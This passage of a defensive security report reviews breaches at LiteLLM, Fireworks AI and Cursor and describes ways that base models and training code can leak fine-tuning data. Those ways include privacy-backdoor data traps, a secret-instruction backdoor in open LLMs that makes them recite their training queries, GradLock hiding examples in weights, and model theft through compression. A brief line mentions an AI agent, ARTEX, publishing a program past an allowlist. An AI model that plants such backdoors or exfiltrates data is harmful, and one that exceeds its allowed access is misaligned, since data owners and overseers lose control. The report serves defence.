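Not every owner replaced its exposed credentials. One large US technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all of them. Beaumont tested them, as the company's rules for researchers allowed, and almost every one still worked. That is only one company, but the Trivy team also failed to replace all its exposed credentials in March, which let TeamPCP back in.

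### Would signed build records have exposed the releases?

TeamPCP bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, which accepted them because TeamPCP used genuine tokens. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the code on GitHub was clean while the package on PyPI was not, so anyone who reviewed the code would have been falsely reassured.

TeamPCP could not have made a signed build record naming LiteLLM's real build without also taking over that build, so a user who required such a record would have rejected both releases. In practice, few users could have required one. PyPI (2026) says that after the attack LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which lets a project publish without a stored token. A missing record is only suspicious if earlier releases had one. Pinning versions would have worked without any help from LiteLLM, and the project's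 official container image, which pins every component, was unaffected.

Seven months later LiteLLM was attacked again. On 21 October, according to LiteLLM (2026), its own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely. Build records would not have exposed the attack, because they would have correctly named LiteLLM's system as the source. After the March attack LiteLLM had added isolated build environments and begun signing its container images, and the company says the attacker had to defeat several independent controls. It replaced its signing key two days after the malicious release. Since November it has signed releases without a stored key, although that would not stop someone who controls the release system.

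### The Fireworks AI breaches

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder read the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. The variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

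Fireworks announced the breach on 9 October and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or training data. It corrected this a month later, after hiring Unit 42 to investigate. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the correction, which adds billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". Like Hugging Face's early statements, Fireworks' first statement reflected only what the company had examined so far.

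One customer, Uber, had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to work in, which held images of drivers' licences and text extracted from them. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that someone used Fireworks' credentials to copy this data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the intrusion. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection the same day, so an earlier warning could have prevented the theft. Uber's alerts were on but did not fire, because the thief had valid credentials and accessed the data by the usual route. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

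#### The way in through a cloud provider

Fireworks kept its research and development machines with an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers hit this provider on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used it to reach the development machines and ran a job that exposed more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites a Bloomberg report that the intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Replacing Fireworks' own passwords after 6 October would not have closed this route, because it ran through the provider.

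Development machines tend to be less protected than the systems that serve customers, since engineers need freedom to experiment on them. This weaker protection is a reason to keep customer data off development machines.

#### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to sort conversations with its AI assistant by topic, so that administrators could see how their staff used it. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) sets out how the news reached Notion:

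| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reported access to a small dataset, which at first seemed to be made-up test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks said the intruder might have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed that the data included chat transcripts |
| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers |
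| 11 November | Notion cancelled keys to its own service that it had found in the transcripts |

The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces (the accounts that teams share). Most transcripts did not name the writer or the workspace, but they contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

Notion's contract required Fireworks not to keep the data. Head Topics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, a Japanese news summary, says Notion's investigation found that the Fireworks service it used had kept the data anyway. Fireworks says it found no impact on its services for running models, which keep nothing by default, but that doesn't explain where the transcripts came from. A promise not to store data can help a customer in a lawsuit, but is hard to check beforehand.

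### From stolen data to a tampered extension

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent and used Fireworks to train and run models. In Cursor's case, the attacker began by copying data and ended up distributing malicious software to other people. The steps below draw mainly on Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) and Lazzaroni's *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

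1. Cursor gave Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used for sharing data. The key allowed Fireworks to read the files but not change them.
2. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the files. They included traces, which are records of what the coding agent did in a session. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's data out of training.
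3. Some traces contained API keys that nobody had masked. The attacker used these to enter several online services that Cursor's staff relied on, which held archived source code, customer emails, usage figures and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions (add-ons for the editor).

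Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the malicious copies carried the genuine extension's identifier and remained available for about 11 hours. They tried to set up permanent remote access to the user's computer. At most 5,000 users received a copy, and Cursor has not said how many computers the attacker could enter. Errors in the code limited the attack, and so did its need for administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked. Uninstalling the extension does not remove the remote access, so anyone affected also has to clean the computer.

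Cursor disclosed the tampering on 30 October and traced it to Fireworks two weeks later. Cursor deactivated the key, stopped using Fireworks to run models, rebuilt its extension marketplace and replaced the exposed credentials. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* says Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after the tampering.

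Cursor had given Fireworks only read access, which should have prevented tampering, but the files contained credentials for other systems. According to Cursor, the exposed API keys belonged to fewer than 0.01% of its customers, though an attacker needs only one working key. The keys to Cursor's own services presumably came from its staff, who probably use the product themselves.

A signature check catches swaps like the one in the last step. The attacker had not changed Anthropic's systems or Open VSX, the public catalogue that Cursor draws on, so if the editor had compared each cached extension with a hash or signature from the original source, it would have rejected the altered copies.

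### How the two breaches compare

| | Mercor | Fireworks AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier held | Contractors' interviews and identity documents, and knowledge of how its customers train models | Customers' datasets, chat transcripts, unfinished models and stored secrets, and keys to some customers' own storage |
| How long the access lasted | The malicious releases were available for about three hours, but Mercor did not say how long anyone was in its systems | From 6 October or earlier to at least 7 October, and again on 24 October |
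| How customers learned | Mercor said it would contact them directly. The breach was public by 1 April, eight days after the malicious releases | Fireworks sent notices from 7 to 9 October and more in November, and twice had to widen its account of what was taken |

The number of hours the thieves had access is a poor measure of the damage, because they copied credentials that kept working after they were shut out. Fireworks says it spotted the 24 October intrusion the same day. Notion heard about it nine days later and took another six days to learn that real conversations were involved. Notion was right to disconnect on 3 November, when the stolen data still looked like test data.

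The three Fireworks customers may not all be victims of the same intrusion. David notes that each company blames Fireworks, but no public statement confirms that one intrusion affected all three. The dates suggest that Uber's data was stolen in the first intrusion and Notion's in the second. It isn't clear when the attacker took Cursor's key.

### What would have reduced the loss

#### Sending less, for less time

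Cursor's shared storage still held traces from 2025 in the autumn of 2026. Most were therefore at least nine months old, and Fireworks had probably finished with them. Deleting each batch after its training job would have left the attacker with fewer conversations and keys.

Tarnbrook could send the labelling firm its 400,000 claims in 40 weekly batches of 10,000, after masking names and addresses. The firm needs to know why a claim was refused, which rarely depends on who made it. Someone who broke into the shared storage in any one week would find 2.5% of the claims. But if the labelling firm kept every finished batch on its own server, a thief who broke into that server in the last week would find all of them. Tarnbrook can require deletion by contract, but Notion's experience suggests it shouldn't rely on that.

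It would be better for the labellers to log in and read the letters on Tarnbrook's machines, so that the labelling firm has no copy to lose. Uber had a similar arrangement, with the licence data in a cloud environment that Uber managed. This helped Uber cut off the supplier within a day, but the thief had already copied the data. A limit on how much the supplier's account could download would have helped, since the alerts were useless against valid credentials.

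#### Removing secrets before sharing

Secrets get into training data because people paste them into chats and agents print them while working. Cursor could have searched the traces for keys before sharing them, much as Truffle Security searched Hugging Face's public datasets. Searching finds keys with a recognisable format more reliably than ordinary passwords, so it would have missed some secrets. A company that finds a working key should cancel it as well as mask it, because other copies may exist. Notion cancelled its own keys only after the theft, though it could have searched for them before sending the transcripts because it knows the format of the keys it issues.

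The same goes for support messages. Users had sent passwords to Cursor's support team to get help with a problem, and the passwords were still in the messages when the attacker got in.

#### Keys that open little and expire soon

Fireworks said its attackers wanted to sell stolen access to AI models. In this practice, known as LLMjacking, the owner of the stolen key pays for other people's use. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms with incidents between October and early November. Wiz tracked two stolen keys from different companies. Someone tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. Bulk use began four days later for one key, which received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and seven days later for the other.

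Keys that expired after a day would have been worthless to those resellers. Expiry protects data much less, because a thief may be able to copy a storage area before even the shortest-lived practical key expires. An expiring key would have stopped the attacker from returning to Cursor's shared files, but probably not from copying them once.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage from a stolen key, but they don't protect whatever the key can still access. The credentials stolen from Uber's supplier gave access to nothing else at Uber, so the company lost only the licence data. The key that Wiz saw resold after seven days had restrictions, but over a million calls made with it still succeeded.

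David also advises companies to make a supplier's key work only from the supplier's network. Tarnbrook should do this, because it would stop a thief from using a stolen key anywhere else. It would not have protected Uber if the thief was working from inside the supplier's systems, as Uber's notice suggests. Tarnbrook should also rehearse disconnecting the labelling firm, so that someone on duty knows which keys to cancel and which jobs that will stop.

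## Models and training code that leak the training data

Even if Tarnbrook kept every claim only on its own machines, the claims could still leak through the model. The base model and third-party code can send the data out while the training job runs, or leave it in the trained weights for someone to collect later.

### Two demonstrations on cloud platforms

In January 2023, HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* demonstrated that a hijacked model on Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for developing models, could be used to steal training data from S3, Amazon's file storage. The theft also depended on a customer having misconfigured the storage.

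HiddenLayer pointed out that a malicious package would have worked just as well. For example, between 25 and 30 December 2022, anyone who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux also received a fake package that collected login keys and password files.

PyTorch's restricted loader and safetensors have made loading a model safer, but neither stops a job's account from reading more storage than the job needs.

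Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, which The Hacker News (2024) covered in November, describes two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. One involved custom jobs, which run a customer's own code to tune a model. These jobs ran under an identity that could read every storage bucket and database table in the customer's project, so an attacker who had only the permission to create a custom job could reach all of that data. The identity could also write to the buckets, so an attacker could have poisoned datasets as well as stolen them.

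The other flaw let a malicious model expose the other models in its project. The researchers took an ordinary model, changed its container image so that it opened a reverse shell, and deployed it in a test project. The shell gave them an account with broad read-only access. They used it to download the images of every model deployed in the project, including other teams' models. They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which are the extra weights that fine-tuning produces. Google's console had greyed out the export button for those language models, but the account could read the storage that held the adapters.

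Google fixed both flaws, but researchers have since found others on the same platform. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes one in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the library built a default name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker could register that name first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and uploaded the model to the attacker's bucket. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Vertex AI read it, and an automated function could do so in 0.8 seconds. The flaw affected versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, and Google finished fixing it in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. Unit 42 also showed that an attacker could use an AI agent on Vertex AI to compromise a customer's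 whole cloud environment. Google responded by documenting more explicitly which accounts and resources the platform uses.

Tarnbrook can limit this kind of theft by giving each training job its own identity, which can read one dataset and write to one folder. Somebody has to set up and maintain those identities, and a job will sometimes fail because a permission is missing. A signature check at loading would also have caught the swap Hadad describes. It would not have recovered the model copy the stranger already had, which matters because a model's weights can contain its training data.

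### A base model that traps training examples

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that an attacker can steal training data by changing only the weights of a base model. The attacker runs no code on the victim's machine, so neither safetensors nor a scanner would stop the attack.

The attack recovers a training example from the changes that training makes to a model's weights and biases. A simple unit in a neural network computes h = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a number called the bias. If a training example makes h positive, training changes the weights by −ηgx and the bias by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the rate at which the error changes with h. Dividing the weight change by the bias change gives x, the training example.

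Comparing an ordinary model's weights before and after training reveals very little about individual examples, because thousands of examples change the same weights and their effects mix together. Feng and Tramèr set the initial weights to create units they call data traps, each of which responds to very few examples and then shuts off for the rest of training. This preserves the trapped example in the finished weights, and someone who knows the original values can work it out.

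A trap shuts with a probability of about 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so about one in ten fails to shut in a model that sorts images into ten classes. In a small classifier of that kind with 64 traps, most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also recovered recognisable images from a larger vision model and nearly perfect sentences from BERT, an older language model. Across these tasks, they reconstructed dozens of training examples.

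Dozens of claims would be a tiny share of Tarnbrook's 400,000, but leaking a single customer's medical report would be a serious breach. This attack might not work against Tarnbrook, though. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the victim retrains the whole model to sort inputs into categories, and they did not test LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. The traps also lowered accuracy, and the reported results come from runs in which the model stayed usable.

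The strongest version of the attack requires the finished weights. An attacker who can only query the model learns less, but can still find out with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. The attacker prepares one unit to respond only to that record, then checks after training whether the unit has changed. Membership inference is harmful when the dataset is about something sensitive. If Tarnbrook trained a model only on claims it suspected of fraud, an attacker who confirmed that a claim was in the training data would learn that Tarnbrook suspected it.

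A separate paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a backdoor that makes membership inference more accurate on most of the common types of base model. It recommends that publishers release checksums (hashes) of their models and that users require them. Checksums mainly make it harder to pass off an altered copy of someone else's model, and they don't protect against a publisher who plants the backdoor.

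### A base model that repeats its fine-tuning data

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that suits modern language models better and requires only the ability to send the model messages. Before releasing an open model, its publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data. A query is the user's half of a training example, which at Tarnbrook would be the claim letter. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data, the model still responds to the instruction, but it now repeats the company's queries.

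Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The table shows the share of the 5,000 queries that an attacker recovered word for word.

| What the attacker knows | Best result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the private data | 76.3% |
| The first word of every query, and how many queries start with it | 94.9% |

The secret instruction asks for a query beginning with a particular word, so the attacker has to guess that word. This is easy because the 50 most common first words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the queries in one test dataset and 96.4% in the other. An attacker who wanted Tarnbrook's letters would try "Dear" and be right nearly every time, though extracting 400,000 different letters from one opening would presumably take a great many requests.

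These are the best results, and weaker models leaked less. Models also invent plausible queries that were never in the data, so an attacker can't be sure which queries are real. Fine-tuned models leak a little even without a backdoor. In one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the instruction recovered 9.1% of the queries from the version without a backdoor and 39.6% from the backdoored one.

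#### Why testing misses it

The backdoored Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same as the ordinary model. Tarnbrook could instead ask a model directly to repeat its training data and check whether it does so suspiciously well. This works if the secret instruction resembles the request. A request worded differently from the secret instruction recovered 26.7% of the queries from a backdoored model and 4.6% from an ordinary one. But when Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, too close to the ordinary model's rate to raise suspicion.

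Neither compressing the fine-tuned model to 8 bits nor fine-tuning with LoRA removed the backdoor. Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised more. Hiding the name of the base model would not help much either. Zhang and colleagues added a second backdoor that makes a model respond to one meaningless code word with another. The two models they tested gave the expected reply 99% and 81% of the time, and models without the backdoor never did, so an attacker could check which products were built on the altered model.

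#### A cheap defence

The attack works only if the company trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Many companies probably do this without deciding to, because it was the default in the version of Hugging Face's TRL training library that the researchers used. The researchers measured the leak with an overlap score, 2|p| / (|x| + |r|), where x is the real query, r is the model's attempt and p is the opening that the two share. A perfect copy scores 1. The backdoored Qwen model scored 0.30 on average. When the researchers excluded the queries from what the model was trained to predict, it scored 0.05, lower than an ordinary model trained the usual way.

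Tarnbrook should do this whatever base model it uses. It wants a model that writes decisions, so it probably loses little by not training the model to write claim letters. The model could still leak the decisions. If an adjuster's decision mentions a customer's diagnosis, the model is trained to write that text and might repeat it for someone else.

The risk also depends on who sees the model's answers. Only Tarnbrook's adjusters use its model, but a customer can put anything in a claim letter, including a secret instruction. The adjuster would then be alarmed to see a stranger's letter in place of the draft decision, but the customer would receive that letter only if Tarnbrook emailed drafts to customers automatically.

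### Training code that hides data in the weights

An attacker can alter the training code instead of the base model. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a training tool called GradLock that copies training examples into some of the model's weights before training starts. It then keeps those weights fixed while the rest of the model learns to work around them. Anyone who later gets the model and knows where to look can read the examples in under a second.

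The tests used image classifiers with 100 images hidden in each, and the recovered images were almost identical to the originals. An older technique stores data in the least significant digits of the weights, and routine compression destroys it. GradLock's images were still recognisable after the researchers compressed the weights to 8 bits, and after they deleted 30% of the weights, although some colour was lost. A company can't count on ordinary processing to remove hidden data from a model.

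Language models could probably hold much more hidden data. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, so 100 images take up about 1.2 million weights, and Tarnbrook's model has billions.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on language models hidden in the code that comes with a model. During fine-tuning, the code searches for random strings, such as passwords and keys, and prepares the model to reveal them when it receives a trigger. Altering the weights alone works poorly on such strings, because a password doesn't resemble anything the model has seen before. The attack would suit data like Cursor's agent traces, which contained customers' API keys.

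Isolating the training job does not stop either attack, because the data leaves inside the finished model, which the company wants to take out. Kim and colleagues' example is a trusted research environment, a secure system where researchers can study health records but may release only files that have passed an inspection. The inspectors look for copied data files but not for patients' records among millions of weights.

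Code review seems to be an unreliable defence. Kim and colleagues disguised the malicious code as a convenient helper module, and 93.3% of the people in their study failed to notice it. A reviewer who has been warned would probably do better, but a company that depends on dozens of libraries can't read them all closely, and it would have to repeat the review for each new version. Tarnbrook can reduce the work by using few libraries, pinning their versions, and leaving a model's custom code switched off.

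Comparing an early checkpoint with the last one might also expose GradLock, though the researchers did not try this. The weights that hold the images never change during training, so the comparison should reveal a group of weights that stayed fixed while neighbouring weights changed. Kim and colleagues assumed that the victim does not monitor training updates. The check would take little compute, but an attacker who expected it could let the weights drift a little.

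### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy tackles memorisation itself, by limiting how much any one record can affect the finished model. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and a training method M. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one customer's claim can't make any outcome much more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method caps how much each record can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the sum of the changes. With enough noise, nobody can reliably tell whether a given record contributed.

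Zhang and colleagues tried this against their own attack. They fine-tuned a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 maths problems and gave it a separate maths test.

| Privacy setting | Maths test score | Average overlap with real queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 0.51 |
| ε = 100 | 4.6% | 0.013 |
| ε = 8 | 2.2% | 0.010 |
| ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.009 |

The leak almost disappeared, but the model lost most of its ability in maths, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory. I would expect Tarnbrook's model to lose less ability, because noise that hides one record does less damage among 400,000 records than among 5,000, and choosing between "approve" and "refuse" is easier than solving maths problems. Nobody has measured this for a case like Tarnbrook's, so the company would have to train the model with and without the noise and compare the two versions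 on its test claims.

A loose setting may stop a model from reproducing letters while still revealing who is in the dataset. In the table, ε = 100 stopped the copying nearly as well as ε = 4, but even at ε = 8 the formula allows one record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. Companies have accepted such settings on the assumption that real attackers get nowhere near the theoretical limit. With a suitably altered base model, Feng and Tramèr got close to it using membership inference, and they conclude that loose settings are unsafe unless the model's publisher is trustworthy.

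The noise also gives no protection if the code that adds it is malicious. GradLock copies examples directly into the weights instead of through the training updates, so capping those updates would not affect the copies.

### Choosing among the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the base model's publisher | Altered copies uploaded by strangers | A backdoor planted by the real publisher | Little computing time, but many good models are unsigned |
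| Reviewing the training code | Careless or badly hidden theft | Well-disguised code, and anything in the base model's weights | Engineers' time, again for each new version |
| Isolating the job | Direct uploads, and access to other datasets | Data hidden in the finished model | Setting up and maintaining permissions |
| Not training on the queries | Models that recite queries | Personal details in the answers, and copies made by malicious code | Probably little |
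| Differential privacy | Memorised individual records | Copies made by malicious code | Accuracy, and about 50% more training time and memory |

For Tarnbrook, I would start with isolation and leaving out the queries, which take little effort and help whatever the attacker does. Next, I would choose a verified publisher with a reputation to lose. Differential privacy is worth its drawbacks mainly if outsiders will be able to query or download the model.

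### Facts about the dataset as a whole

A leak can get past all five defences if it concerns no particular customer. In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of injury claims that Tarnbrook refuses. That figure could be useful to a competitor or to a lawyer preparing a case against the company.

Attackers can infer general properties of the training data in several ways. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) found that someone who controls 9% to 10% of the training data can work out how common a chosen property is with over 90% accuracy, though most outsiders could not supply nearly that much data. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, Tian et al. (2023) altered the base model so that models later trained from it differed measurably depending on whether their training data had the property. Their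 attack scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huang et al. (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, used a dataset of medical conversations to show that fine-tuned language models also leak such properties. One of their methods infers the properties from text the model generates.

Malicious training code could do the same with less effort. Code that can hide 100 images in a model could hide a single percentage, and a change that small would be much harder to find.

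Differential privacy doesn't help because it is designed to hide the effect of any single claim, not the refusal rate itself. Removing one claim from 400,000 changes that rate by at most 0.00025 percentage points. The 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* warns that cryptography and protected hardware may also fail against these attacks.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because a general fact about a dataset reveals hardly anything about the people in it. The paper makes an exception for a model trained on one person's phone, where a fact about the dataset is a fact about the phone's owner. That seems right for most of Tarnbrook's customers, but property inference can also target one person in a larger dataset. Tian et al., for example, tested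 whether the training data included pictures of a specific person. A refusal rate can also be a trade secret, even if revealing it harms no customer's privacy.

Most existing defences were designed for classifiers, according to *QuanText* (2026), which proposes one for companies that share text data. A simpler option for Tarnbrook is to train on equal numbers of approved and refused claims, so that an attacker who measured the refusal rate would find 50%. If the real rate is lower, the model would learn that refusals are more common than they are, and its drafts might be too harsh. Other proportions, such as the share of claims from each region, would still be exposed, and an attacker could use some of them to estimate the real refusal rate.

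## Limits on what can leave a training environment

Isolating a training job blocks direct uploads, but Tarnbrook's claims data can also leave through the notebooks, storage and registry around the job. Egress controls limit what can leave a network, where it can go and how fast. Tarnbrook has to identify every route out of the network before it can apply them.

### Four ways out

IBM's X-Force Red team breaks into clients' systems with their permission. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes seven attacks the team has used on the platforms where companies train models. All of them relied on genuine credentials, which intruders can get by phishing or find on file shares or in public code repositories. The study shows what an intruder can do with one password, but doesn't measure how often criminals carry out such attacks.

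Data scientists often work in notebooks, which are web pages where they write code and run it on a remote machine. In one attack, the team logged in as a data scientist, found the password for the company's model registry in a notebook, and used it to download a model.

In another attack, the team found a token for the company's code storage on a file share and used it to alter a project file. Training platforms commonly fetch new code automatically, so a training machine ran the altered file, which gave the team control of the machine. Hawkins notes that these machines often hold credentials for the company's data stores, and sometimes the training data itself.

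Stealing a model from Amazon SageMaker took even less access. An account with read-only access to SageMaker and the storage behind it could list the models and copy their files. Cloud storage holds both datasets and models as files, so a thief with read access to the claims could copy them the same way.

| Way out | How data leaves | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Someone downloads the data, or uses a password left in the code | Passwords stored elsewhere, and access only from the company's network |
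| Training job | The job's code uploads whatever the job can read | No internet access |
| Storage | Someone with a working key copies files to an outside account | Approved destinations only, keys that soon expire, separate rights to read and write |
| Model registry | An account with read access downloads the models | Logs that flag unusual copying |

#### Closing the network

A training job rarely needs internet access. Tarnbrook can copy the base model and the software libraries to its own storage beforehand, then run the job on machines that cannot connect to outside networks.

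A list of approved destinations is easier to work with, but its value depends on how specific it is. A list that allowed all of Hugging Face, for example, would not have stopped the program that the AI agent ARTEX published. Tarnbrook should therefore approve individual storage folders instead of whole websites. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a similar control, which prevents anyone from writing the company's model weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

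A network rule can also fail without anyone noticing, because a job with accidental internet access runs just as well. To catch such mistakes, Anthropic uses automatic tests to check that machines can't exchange traffic when they shouldn't be able to. Tarnbrook could have each training job try to contact an outside address when it starts, and stop the job if the connection succeeds. US agencies gave similar advice for AI agents in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that approved-destination lists and logging work before they restart an agent after an incident.

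#### Keys and rights

Anthropic makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects requests for sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks. Tarnbrook should apply the same network rule to the labelling firm's key, and could use both measures for its own staff's access to the claims.

Separating read and write permissions prevents an attacker from using one stolen key both to steal data and to tamper with models. Hawkins's team needed write access to the storage to replace a SageMaker model with a poisoned copy. Tarnbrook's data scientists rarely need to change the original claims, so their notebooks could have read-only access, preferably to a masked sample.

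Hawkins also recommends treating the people who train models like database administrators, with a separate account for that work. Companies should delete unused machines and model files.

#### Spotting unusual copying

Hawkins wrote searches that check a platform's logs for the steps of a theft. The SageMaker search flags any account that lists the models, looks up their details and downloads files, all from the same address within 24 hours.

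Datasets need a different test, because every training job reads the whole claims dataset and a large read isn't suspicious in itself. Uber's alerts did not fire when a thief used a supplier's valid credentials in the usual way. Tarnbrook could compare each full read of the dataset with the training schedule and raise an alert when no job was due. This would miss malicious code inside a scheduled job, which is another reason to cut off the job's internet access.

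### RAND's Security Level 3

Most of the detailed advice on preventing this kind of theft concerns weights. RAND (2024), a US research institute, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and proposed five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before. It estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state hackers would have a chance above 80%.

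RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out the middle level in detail. It contains 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and aims to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step over 6 to 12 months.

That is between 22 and 44 controls a month, which seems ambitious for an insurer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company added more than 100 controls to meet its own standard for weights, and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. If Tarnbrook had 500 staff, the same share would be 26 people.

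RAND adapted its controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so many of them should suit datasets too. NIST (2026) is adapting the same catalogue to the training, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. The table covers how well some measures for protecting model weights would work for Tarnbrook's claims. Most of the measures come from RAND's 2024 study or a separate RAND guide, and Anthropic uses the second-person approval and the transfer limits.

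| Measure for weights | Applied to the claims dataset |
|---|---|
| Keep few copies, all on monitored systems | More important, because extracts end up in notebooks, test folders and suppliers' systems |
| Give few people access | Harder, because someone has to read claims to clean and label them |
| Make a second person approve access | Suitable for copying the whole dataset, too slow for opening single claims |
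| Encrypt the files and limit access by role | Works unchanged |
| Watch for insider theft | Works, but must also cover the labelling firm |
| Use confidential computing | Protects the data during a training job, but not while a person reads it |
| Limit the transfer rate | Works poorly, because the dataset is small |

The main difference is that people need to read the claims, whereas hardly anyone needs to look at individual weights. Network controls can't stop an engineer from photographing a medical report on a screen. Masking names would make such a photograph less harmful, and Tarnbrook should do this for the labelling firm anyway.

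### Limits on transfer rate

In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a limit would make them slow to copy and give security staff a chance to notice the traffic and block it. Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions. Tarnbrook would benefit from the same exercise even if the limit never stopped a theft.

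rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, lists transfer limits first among ten controls on weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Its 2025 and February 2026 reports don't give the rate either, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of limiting outbound data. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever the attack.

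#### How long a theft takes

A file of S bytes takes 8S/R seconds to leave through a connection that carries R bits per second. At 100 megabits per second, four terabytes of weights take about 3.7 days. If Tarnbrook's 400,000 claims amount to 15 gigabytes, they take 20 minutes.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights | 4 terabytes | 3.7 days | 370 days |
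| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Tarnbrook's 400,000 claims | 15 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| The 2,000 test claims | 75 megabytes | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |

An alert team can respond usefully if copying the data takes 3.7 days, but 20 minutes is barely enough to read the alert and call a colleague. Hugging Face's staff had a whole weekend and still didn't connect their alerts in time. Even a key that expires after an hour gives a thief three times as long as the 20-minute copy takes.

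The second row of the table comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They found that a thief could compress stolen weights far more than companies normally do, because the thief can spend computing time repairing the model afterwards. They estimated that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible, which would cut a theft from months to days. They measured the 16-fold figure on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and the evidence for the largest reductions is less direct. A company that bases its limit on the raw file size could still set it far too high.

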